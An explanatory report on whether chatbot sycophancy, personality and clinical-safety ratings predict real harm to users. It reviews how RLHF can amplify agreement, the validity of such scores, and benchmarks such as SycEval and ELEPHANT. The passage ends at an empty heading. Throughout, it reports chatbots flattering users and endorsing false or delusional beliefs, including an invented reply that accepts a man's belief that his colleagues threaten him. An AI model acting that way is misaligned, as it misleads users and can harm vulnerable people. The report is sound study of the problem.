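# Do Sycophancy and Personality Ratings of Chatbots Predict Harm to Their Users?

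## The ratings and the harms they are meant to warn of

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which more than 900 million people use each week, according to the company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). They ask it for recipes and computer code, but also for advice about quarrels, illnesses and money, and some talk to it as they would to a friend. Developers and outside researchers score chatbots on how much they flatter and agree with users, and on personality traits such as warmth. The worry is that a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear will lead some of them into bad decisions, unhealthy attachment, deeper delusion or a suicidal crisis. Even if chatbots cause these harms, the scores could be poor warnings, because the chatbots that score worst may not be the ones whose users fare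 worst.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model to be a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. It then writes its own responses to prompts, each response is rated, and developers update the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals" that measure whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

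The trouble can start when developers train chatbots on which replies people like. Annotators compare two replies and pick the better one, or users press a thumbs-up button. Since people cannot judge every reply that training produces, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would choose. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

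Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the procedure makes a chatbot more inclined to endorse a user's false belief. Write r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to message x. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a rater picks reply y over reply y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Idealised training turns the model's original probabilities π₀ into

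π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)),

where β expresses how hard the developer pushes for reward. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that a message contains a mistake, that the original model agrees with it in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and that raters pick the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections another, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The chatbot then agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5. A mild leaning among raters has become a strong one in the product. Had the raters leaned towards correction, the same training would have made the chatbot less sycophantic, and a model that almost never agreed with the mistake to begin with would hardly move.

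Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

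The evidence that human raters favour sycophancy is weaker than popular accounts of RLHF suggest. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply won. But no single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three collections of human choices and separated agreement that the facts supported from agreement that they did not. In all three, the two replies were most often equally validating. When they differed, raters more often preferred the more validating one. As a share of all comparisons, the margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in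 another and 1.5 in the third, and much of this preference concerned users who were right. Where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, validating replies won by 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and lost by 2.3 points among the annotators of a project designed to sample diverse values. So how much ratings reward sycophancy depends a good deal on the developer's choice of raters and instructions. Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. In the same paper, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

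Still, in live use, people sometimes approve of conversations that don't serve them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) flagged conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the feedback that users had submitted, the flagged conversations received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline.

### What the ratings measure

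From here on, sycophancy means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Telling users they are right when they are does not count. Researchers define the term differently. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with false beliefs, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues also include undue validation of a user's preferences and self-assessments.

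A personality rating measures a stable trait in how a chatbot responds, such as warmth, deference or emotional expressiveness. It does not measure whether a reply is right, since a warm reply can contain a firm correction. Clinicians also rate how safely a chatbot handles people in distress. This report uses "appropriateness score" to mean any sycophancy, personality or clinical safety rating. The scorer may be a human expert or an automated judge, which is a language model that scores another model's responses against written criteria.

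In an invented exchange, a man writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that his colleagues are sending him coded threats through the office calendar, and that he has stopped going to work. The chatbot replies, "That sounds frightening, and it makes sense to stay away until you feel safe. What have you noticed in the calendar?" A clinician rates the reply's suitability as 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The tone is kind, but the chatbot accepts the man's premise, supports his withdrawal, and doesn't ask about sleep, safety or whether someone is with him. An automated judge uses the scale of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which runs from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It classifies the reply as implicit validation, a 5, and flags it because the man's claim lacks support. A second run of the judge might classify the same reply as a clarifying question, a 2, because of its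 closing question, and not flag it. On a warmth scale, the reply would score near the top.

Judges of this kind can agree closely with human raters. The one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority label of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples, after the labellers had discussed the cases they disagreed on. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The clinician and the judge in the example scored only the text, without any information on whether the man went back to work, called his sister or ended up in hospital.

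### Four outcomes

An outcome is what happens to a user after exposure to a chatbot, measured independently of the rating. Four matter here.

A *bad decision* is a choice, based at least partly on a chatbot's replies, that damages the user's health, money or relationships or that the user comes to regret. It is probably the most common of the four harms, because any request for advice can lead to one. Nobody can tell from chat logs how often it happens, since users rarely report back on what they did, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues found some who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and later wrote that the words had not been their own. Experiments have studied the step before the decision. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises two, with a total of 1,604 participants, in which people who read or discussed interpersonal disputes with a sycophantic chatbot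 felt more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

*Emotional dependence* means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other relationships, obligations or well-being. Heavy use alone does not count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment.

A *delusion* is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear contrary evidence, and that other people of the same culture do not share. Delusions are common in psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality and their thinking, beliefs, emotions, motivation and perception change (Australian Psychological Society, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*). They also occur in mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep. A chatbot *reinforces* a delusion when its replies make the belief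 firmer, more elaborate or more likely to govern what the person does. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues counted conversations instead, and found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand.

A *suicidal crisis* means active planning, an attempt or a death. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Attempts and deaths must be rarer.

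The Australian Psychological Society calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these small percentages amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million who talk about suicide. However, these are counts of signs in messages, and OpenAI warns that detecting anything so rare means accepting some false positives. The counts also don't separate users whom a chatbot made worse from those who were already ill or those whom it helped. Nobody can use them to work out how many users chatbots harm, and that number could be far lower.

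The outcomes also differ in when they appear and who is in a position to notice them. The entries below are judgements based on the nature of each outcome, not measurements.

| Outcome | How soon it appears | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decision | Changed intentions within minutes, the decision within days, the cost sometimes only after months | The user and whoever bears the cost, such as a partner, employer or bank |
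| Emotional dependence | Weeks to months of repeated use | The user, friends and family; the developer in part, from hours of use and what the user writes |
| Reinforced delusion | Days to months | Family and clinicians; the person affected often cannot see that the belief is false |
| Suicidal crisis | Hours to months, sometimes without warning | Family, emergency services, hospitals and coroners; the developer only if the user writes about it |

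For the two gravest outcomes, then, the company that holds the conversation is seldom the party that learns how it ended.

### Why the link matters

Developers already let these scores influence which models they release. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and that personality problems could block a launch, even if the evidence came from "proxy measurements". That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated judges found that 97% of an updated GPT-5 model's replies complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. In conversations touching on psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figures were 92% and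 27%.

Those large gains in appropriateness scores come from test cases that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The figures also measure only the replies, not what happened to the people who received them. A launch rule based on these scores protects users if the scores predict harm. Otherwise, a developer could approve a dangerous model because it scored well, or spend its effort improving the scores while the harm continues.

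Public officials have largely taken the link for granted. Attorneys General (2025) wrote on 9 December to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and seven other addressees about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists 42 signatories, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, though news reports often say 42 states. The attorneys general define sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. They define a "delusional output" as a chatbot's reply that is false or likely to mislead, including one that presents the chatbot as human, so the term does not refer to a delusion in the user.

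They argue that RLHF encourages replies that match users' beliefs, citing Sharma, Tong and colleagues, and that too much weight on thumbs-up data makes this worse, citing OpenAI's own account. The resulting outputs, they write, have harmed both vulnerable people and people with no prior vulnerability. They list deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, along with a murder-suicide, domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalisations for psychosis. Their sources for these harms are news stories, a court order and a medical case report. This material can show that something went badly wrong in particular conversations, but it does not compare chatbots, so it cannot show that users of more sycophantic ones come to harm more often.

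The letter ends with sixteen demands that the companies were to commit to by 16 January 2026. Among other things, the officials want companies to run safety tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, publish the results, allow independent audits, recall products they cannot make safe, and directly notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs. The officials do not expressly ask developers to check whether their test results predict what happens to users, but they also want public incident logs and complaint statistics, which would supply some of the data for such a check.

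Legal pressure has grown since. Ghaffary and Larson (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*, reported a joint inquiry in June, and in October eight states sued OpenAI. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and encourage self-harm. No court has yet established this. Developers, regulators and courts all rely on the same untested prediction that fewer users will come to harm with a model that scores better.

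## What it takes for a rating to predict harm

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, tested whether ratings of doctors predicted later complaints from patients. The study covered 3,424 physicians who took a Canadian examination between 1993 and 1996, part of which scored how well they communicated with patients. The researchers linked those scores to complaints that patients filed up to 2005 and that medical regulators retained after investigation. Physicians who scored two standard deviations lower on communication (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average) had 1.38 times as many complaints, or 1.17 more per 100 physicians a year, according to Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*.

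Nobody appears to have published a study that correlates a chatbot's sycophancy, personality or safety score with what later happened to its users. The case for treating these scores as warnings therefore rests on indirect evidence. Much of that evidence is about other qualities of a rating, which are easy to mistake for the ability to predict harm.

### Prediction and its lookalikes

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome measured later. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to establish it. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely they rise and fall together. If an automated judge rates a conversation as sycophantic and then decides from the same transcript whether the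 user came to harm, the two measures are not independent, and a correlation between them does not show that the rating predicts harm.

A score can predict an outcome even if no one has a theory of why it does. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because it may predict something that matters on the job.

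*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result across raters, prompts and occasions. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a safety test in which one language model plays the user, a second replies, and a third grades the conversation, with results on a scale from 0 to 100. For ordinary safety-trained models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs was within a point of it. Differences between the models under test also accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between the models playing the user or the grader. These results make the test usable for comparing models. But a test can be reliable without measuring safety, and *When No Benchmark Exists* cautions that reliability doesn't prove that the scores reflect safety in real use.

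*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named for. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a test of whether models decline harmful requests, uses a strict definition, which requires that the trait exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. One way to gather evidence of validity is to vary the trait on purpose. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), researchers built some chatbots to be highly sycophantic and others not to be. The two groups' average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, so the scale clearly responds to sycophancy. But even a perfect measure of sycophancy would not predict harm if sycophancy did not harm users.

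Studies of mental health chatbots often check a rating against expert judgement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) holds that a safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in this field must align with expert clinicians to be valid. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports "criterion validity" because its automated scores agreed with a psychiatrist's at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In older usage, however, the criterion is what the tester wants to predict. A psychiatrist who reads the same transcript as the automated judge is giving a second opinion on the chatbot's replies rather than measuring an outcome.

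Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this problem with a test for "compulsive rigidity" that researchers check against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist calls one patient rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If the test and the psychiatrist agree, they argue, researchers should conclude that both assess some common factor, and have no reason to treat the psychiatrist's opinion as the truth and the test as an approximation of it. They also defend starting with expert opinion, by comparison with thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers proved better than that sense only later, when they gave consistent melting points and fitted a theory of heat. A chatbot rating could also start from expert opinion and improve on it, but researchers would need something else to check it against,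 and outcomes are the obvious candidate.

*Causation* is a separate question, because a rating can predict harm even if the trait it measures doesn't cause it. If lonely people prefer warm chatbots and would have withdrawn from their friends anyway, warmth ratings would predict withdrawal, but making the chatbots colder would not reduce it.

A real cause of harm can also be a very poor predictor of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users have a sycophantic chatbot and that it doubles their yearly risk of a suicidal crisis, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Sycophancy then causes a third of all crises, which among 900 million users would be 4,500 extra crises a year. Yet the correlation between having such a chatbot and having a crisis is only about 0.001, because almost no one in either group has a crisis. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the danger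 is small.

Whether a score has to measure a cause of harm depends on how people use it. A company that wants to send a helpline number to people in danger only needs a score that predicts who they are. But a company that trains a model to be less sycophantic in order to protect its users assumes that sycophancy itself causes harm.

### Models, conversations and users

A developer might use appropriateness scores to choose between models, flag conversations, or find users who need help. The unit of analysis, which receives the score and has to be matched with an outcome, is the model in the first use, the conversation in the second, and the user in the third.

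| Use | What receives the score | Outcome to compare it with | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | A model, averaged over many test conversations | The rate of harm among that model's users | Whether to release the model |
| Flagging conversations | A single conversation | What happens to the user afterwards | Whether to review the conversation or change the reply |
| Identifying users at risk | One person's conversations over weeks or months | That person's later health and circumstances | Whether to offer help |

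Good results for one use of a rating don't carry over to another. Suppose a general assistant gives sycophantic replies to 40% of its users, and a companion app gives them to 20%. On the assistant, 2% of the users who get such replies become emotionally dependent, compared with 1% of the rest. On the app, which attracts lonelier people, the figures are 8% and 4%. Users who get sycophantic replies have twice the risk on both products, so flagging those conversations does identify people in more danger. But ranking the products by sycophancy would wrongly place the assistant as the riskier one, when 1.4% of its users become dependent, compared with 4.8% of the app's. The ranking is wrong because the app's users were more vulnerable to begin with. This is confounding, a distortion that arises when something else affects both a person's chatbot use and the outcome.

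A rating can also rank chatbots correctly but fail to identify the users in trouble. A chatbot that flatters nearly everyone may deserve its place at the bottom of a ranking, but a flag for flattery would mark nearly all of its conversations.

Predictions about individuals are harder still. The two figures for the Canadian physicians imply that the yearly complaint rate rose from about 3 per 100 physicians to about 4 when scores were two standard deviations lower. A licensing body can reasonably respond by teaching communication better, but it could not use the score to identify the physicians who will receive a complaint next year, because the great majority of poor communicators won't.

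An automated judge's agreement with clinicians needs to be checked separately for whole conversations and single exchanges. The judge that agreed with a psychiatrist at 0.73 was scoring whole conversations. When 27 clinicians rated single exchanges, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. The two checks used different raters and different statistics, so the gap may not be due to the length of text being rated. But the 0.73 figure doesn't show how well a system that flags individual replies would agree with clinicians.

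A good test can fail in one of its uses. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because levels are often high when there is no cancer, the results lead to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. It remains a useful marker for patients already treated for the disease. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to what people take a score to mean and what they do because of it, and is not a fixed property of the test. Asking whether a sycophancy benchmark is valid therefore requires specifying a use, such as predicting harm to users.

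### How noise and narrow ranges hide a link

Suppose that sycophancy and harm really are linked. Researchers would still see a weaker link than the true one, because they measure both things with error. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* gives a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman for correcting this, which can be turned round to show how much of the link survives:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

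Here r is the correlation, and each reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that does not come from measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.5, the score's reliability is 0.6 and the outcome's reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27. The share of variation explained falls more steeply, from 25% to 7.5%.

Researchers can recover some of this loss by averaging many runs of an automated judge that gives inconsistent labels, like the one in the calendar example. But even a score with no error would correlate with the outcome at only 0.35 here, because the outcome is also measured with error. People misremember how dependent they were, and hospital records omit crises that never reached a hospital.

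The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful if researchers take both measures from the same chat log. A user who writes dramatically may raise both the judge's sycophancy rating and an automated estimate of distress, and the observed correlation could then be higher than the true one.

Comparing the models on the market may also reveal little about harm if they all score alike. Cheng and colleagues (2026), as reported by The Decoder, measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done. People endorsed the users' actions 39% of the time, the least sycophantic model 77%, and the most sycophantic 94%. The models are thus within 17 percentage points of each other, and all are far above the human figure. A comparison among them might find little difference in harm, but that wouldn't show that sycophancy is harmless, because no model in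 the comparison endorses users' actions about as often as people do.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If the true correlation starts at 0.5, as before, and each extra point of sycophancy always adds the same amount of harm, shrinking the spread of the models' true scores to 30% of what it was lowers the true correlation to 0.17. The score also becomes less reliable, because the measurement noise stays the same while the real differences between models get much smaller. Cook and Hatala mention that reliability is typically lower among trainee doctors of similar ability. With the same noise as in the earlier example, the observed correlation drops from 0.27 to about 0.04, even though each point of sycophancy adds as much harm as before.

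The Canadian researchers did not have this problem. Scores on the clinical skills examination spanned about seven standard deviations among the physicians entering practice, according to the Medical Council of Canada (2009). The researchers also had thousands of physicians to compare, whereas a ranking of eleven chatbots has only eleven data points, however many users each chatbot has. Experimenters can widen the range by building chatbots at the extremes, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* did. If users of the extreme versions fared differently, that would be good evidence that sycophancy matters, but it would not settle whether the smaller differences between commercial products matter.

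According to Messick, researchers may have to forgo a direct study of scores and outcomes when samples are small, outcome measures are unreliable or contaminated, or the range of scores is highly restricted. A comparison of chatbots could have all of these problems. In such cases, he allows validation to rely on other evidence, provided that it forms a compelling argument for the intended use of the score.

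### The argument in five premises

Michael Kane, a theorist of testing, developed a way to examine such an argument. As Cook and Hatala explain it, Kane divides the path from a performance to a decision into four inferences: the score captures the performance (scoring), it holds across the whole range of test tasks (generalisation), it reflects what happens outside the test (extrapolation), and it justifies the decision that people base on it. Researchers write down every assumption in advance, decide which are most doubtful, and test those first.

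The claim that a more sycophantic or otherwise worse-rated model will do more harm to its users depends on five assumptions.

1. **The score measures a stable trait.** A model that looks sycophantic on one test should look sycophantic on another. Safety tests in a neighbouring field don't inspire confidence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that the ranking of models changed with the choice of benchmark.
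2. **The trait appears in deployment.** The model should behave with real users as it did in the test. Many tests use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks shifted by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.
3. **Exposure changes users.** People must come to think, feel or act differently from how they would have with a better-rated chatbot. If the same people would have sought flattery from a friend or an online forum, the chatbot may have changed little.
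4. **Those changes lead to severe harm.** Feeling more in the right after a quarrel is a long way from losing a marriage, and a firmer odd belief is a long way from psychosis. Most experiments stop at the early change, which is useful only if it can stand in for the later harm.
5. **Differences between models are large enough to matter.** Sycophancy might harm people while the gap between two products on sale makes no detectable difference to anyone.

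In Kane's scheme, the first premise covers scoring and generalisation, the next three cover extrapolation, and the fifth relates to the decision.

Modest doubts about each premise add up because all of them must be true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five have only a 33% chance of being true together. Strong evidence for one premise also can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. Even many experiments showing that flattery makes people more sure of themselves wouldn't make the fifth premise any more likely.

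Some uses of a score don't require all five premises. A company that flags conversations within a single product doesn't need the fifth, because it isn't choosing between models, and it can accept a model whose sycophancy varies between conversations. A company that only wants to find users in danger doesn't need the third, because a conversation can show that a user is in crisis even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. A company that uses scores to protect users when deciding whether to release a model needs all five.

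### From bad replies to harmed users

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied on simple proportions, such as the share of replies that passed, and so ignored how severe a failure was. They also warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. To illustrate how scores could be brought closer to the real world, they tested chatbots on scenarios involving the mental health of American teenagers and weighted the results by how many teenagers each chatbot was likely to reach.

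The calculation has two steps. For a model m and a type of problem c, the monthly exposure is

E = N × f × π × q,

where N is the estimated number of US teenagers who have used generative AI for mental health advice (5.4 million), f is an assumed number of interactions a month, π is the reach of the platform, and q is how common the problem is. The "potential-harm burden" is then

B = E × average of (σ × g) over the test scenarios,

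where σ is the severity of the scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is how far the chatbot's replies fell short on five counselling skills, such as building an alliance with the teenager. A language model graded the replies. On a sample of 30, its grades exactly matched an expert's 77% of the time.

The weighting strongly affects the results. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same share of replies below the "Good" threshold, 12.5%, but the OpenAI model's burden was about 14 times as high. It had an estimated 46,200 monthly interactions, about 20 times Claude's 2,300. Its burden per interaction was about a third lower than Claude's, so the gap comes from the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the smallest share of inadequate replies, 9.7%, but seven times Claude's burden.

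The burden is more useful than the raw score to a public health official deciding which company to call first, because a small flaw in a very popular chatbot can affect more people than a large flaw in an obscure one. The number of other users doesn't matter to a parent choosing a chatbot.

Neither of them learns how many teenagers come to harm. Yu and colleagues say so themselves: the burden does not estimate the probability of harm, the number of people harmed or any clinical outcome. The formula lacks the probability of harm given a bad response. More exactly, it lacks the *difference* that a bad response makes, since a teenager in crisis may come to harm after a good reply too. With that term, a simple version would read

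extra harm = E × b × (h₁ − h₀),

where b is the share of replies that are bad, h₁ is the probability of harm after a bad reply, and h₀ is the probability of harm for the same teenagers after an adequate one. The severity weight σ can't fill the gap. It expresses how serious the teenager's situation is, and the missing term expresses how much the reply changes it.

The answer depends almost entirely on how much each bad reply adds to the chance of serious harm. If it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance, then 10,000 bad replies a month harm ten teenagers a month. If it adds a 1 in a million chance, they harm one teenager about every eight years. Yu and colleagues' burden figures are compatible with both. The added chance may also differ between chatbots, because some attract more vulnerable users or hold longer conversations. If so, even the comparison between products could be wrong.

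One estimate in the same paper does include a term of this kind. To estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform, Yu and colleagues start from a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. They multiply that failure rate by the share of relevant requests, the number of queries a year, the average damages, and the rate at which infringements lead to litigation, which they put at about 0.2%. The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Without the litigation rate, it would have been 500 times as high. They could roughly estimate that rate because lawsuits leave public records, but there is usually no such record when a teenager closes the chat window after a bad reply.

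### The nearest studies

Evidence linking scores to real outcomes is also scarce in medical education. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* notes that earlier reviews had found no study linking doctors' scores on one type of examination, taken after a training course, to their later practice or their patients' health. The paper's case for prediction draws on work by Tamblyn and colleagues, including the complaint data.

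Among studies of chatbots, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes close to providing the evidence needed on outcomes. It reports five preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans in advance, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One study followed a representative US sample for three weeks as people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and measured how they experienced their close relationships. That outcome is much closer to real life than a rating of a transcript. But the studies examined exposure to sycophantic AI, not whether the scores of released models predict how each model's users fare. They therefore support the third premise, for a fairly mild outcome, but don't test the fifth. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones,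 which complicates any comparison of products. Outside an experiment, the people who use the most sycophantic models may already differ from other users.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) tested whether people's use of social chatbots predicted their later well-being. It measured how intensely they used the chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with later well-being once the analysis accounted for initial well-being and continued use. There were small negative indirect associations through continued use, between −0.02 and −0.03. The analysis did not score the chatbots' replies, so it can't show whether heavy users of a more sycophantic chatbot fared worse than equally heavy users of a less sycophantic one.

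## Whether the ratings measure one stable trait

Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on the SycEval test and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. If both tests measured the same trait, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the tests instead measure different behaviours under the same name. One model's place in two rankings is weak evidence against the first premise, that the score measures a stable trait, but the tests do differ a great deal in what they count.

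### What each test counts

*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model changes a factual answer when challenged. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, and a challenger disputes the answer with one of four rebuttals, which range in strength from a plain contradiction to one that includes a fabricated citation. Another language model grades the answers before and after. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy, including a change from wrong to right. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) puts SycEval's overall rate at nearly 58% and notes that most of the changes were from wrong to right. Much of what the test counts as sycophancy is therefore a model correcting itself, although SycEval also reports the two directions separately.

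ELEPHANT deals with personal dilemmas, which have no factual answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others, and define sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. An automated judge decides whether each reply validates the user's feelings, whether it hedges instead of giving clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. The model's score for each behaviour is

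S = average over all prompts of (s_model − s_human),

where s is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the eleven models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people, so S was 0.50. They accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, and people did so 60% of the time.

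A fourth measure uses quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model sees each quarrel once as told by the person the forum cleared and once from the other party's side, in a version GPT-4o wrote. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test, which counted how often a model sided with users the forum had blamed. The newer measure is better because a model that disagrees with the forum may just apply different moral standards, while one that clears both parties is agreeing with whoever asks.

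*The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures readers' impressions of a conversation. Readers rate eight statements from 1 to 5, three about uncritical agreement, three about obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and two about excitement. Three related factors fitted the ratings better than a single factor, though the researchers also found evidence of a general factor behind all eight statements. Syco-bench divides sycophancy differently, into four subtests that Celebi and colleagues list as picking sides, mirroring the user, attribution bias and accepting delusions.

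### Two replies to the same man

The man who believed his colleagues were threatening him through the office calendar got a reply that called this frightening, said it made sense to stay away from work, and asked what he had noticed. Suppose a second chatbot had replied, "That sounds frightening, and you must be exhausted. I don't think the calendar entries are threats, though. Have you slept, and is anyone with you tonight?"

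The table contains judgements of both replies, made by hand using the tests' criteria, not the output of the tests. Pulipaka and colleagues built one of these tests, FIGS, which scores sycophancy separately from whether a chatbot acknowledges what the user is going through.

| Test | Reply that accepts the threats | Reply that doubts them |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | No score, as there is no reference answer | No score |
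| ELEPHANT: validation | Flagged | Flagged |
| ELEPHANT: indirectness | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| ELEPHANT: framing | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Social Sycophancy Scale: all items | 2.9 out of 5 | 1.9 out of 5 |
| Social Sycophancy Scale: uncritical agreement | 4.3 out of 5 | 2.0 out of 5 |
| Syco-bench | Fails on accepting delusions | Passes |
| FIGS: sycophancy | Fails | Passes |
| FIGS: acknowledging the user | Passes | Passes |

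The overall score of 2.9 is worrying because, in the scale's second study, chatbots instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70, while those instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09. A reply that confirms a frightening false belief can score this low overall because it is calm and doesn't flatter, and only the items on uncritical agreement would show the problem.

ELEPHANT's validation measure failed to distinguish sound replies from flattering ones in an experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues. For each of 50 user prompts, a model wrote two replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. One ended with the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The validation measure flagged all of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The framing measure did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but it often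 flagged sound replies too in a second experiment that varied the style of delivery. The FIGS judge flagged none of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones, though its designers also designed the replies.

ELEPHANT scores a model on validation by how much more often it validates than people do, and says that whether validation is appropriate depends on the context. Even so, a model that began every reply with a sentence of sympathy and then gave excellent advice would score 0.78, because people validate in only 22% of their replies.

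### Whether the tests agree

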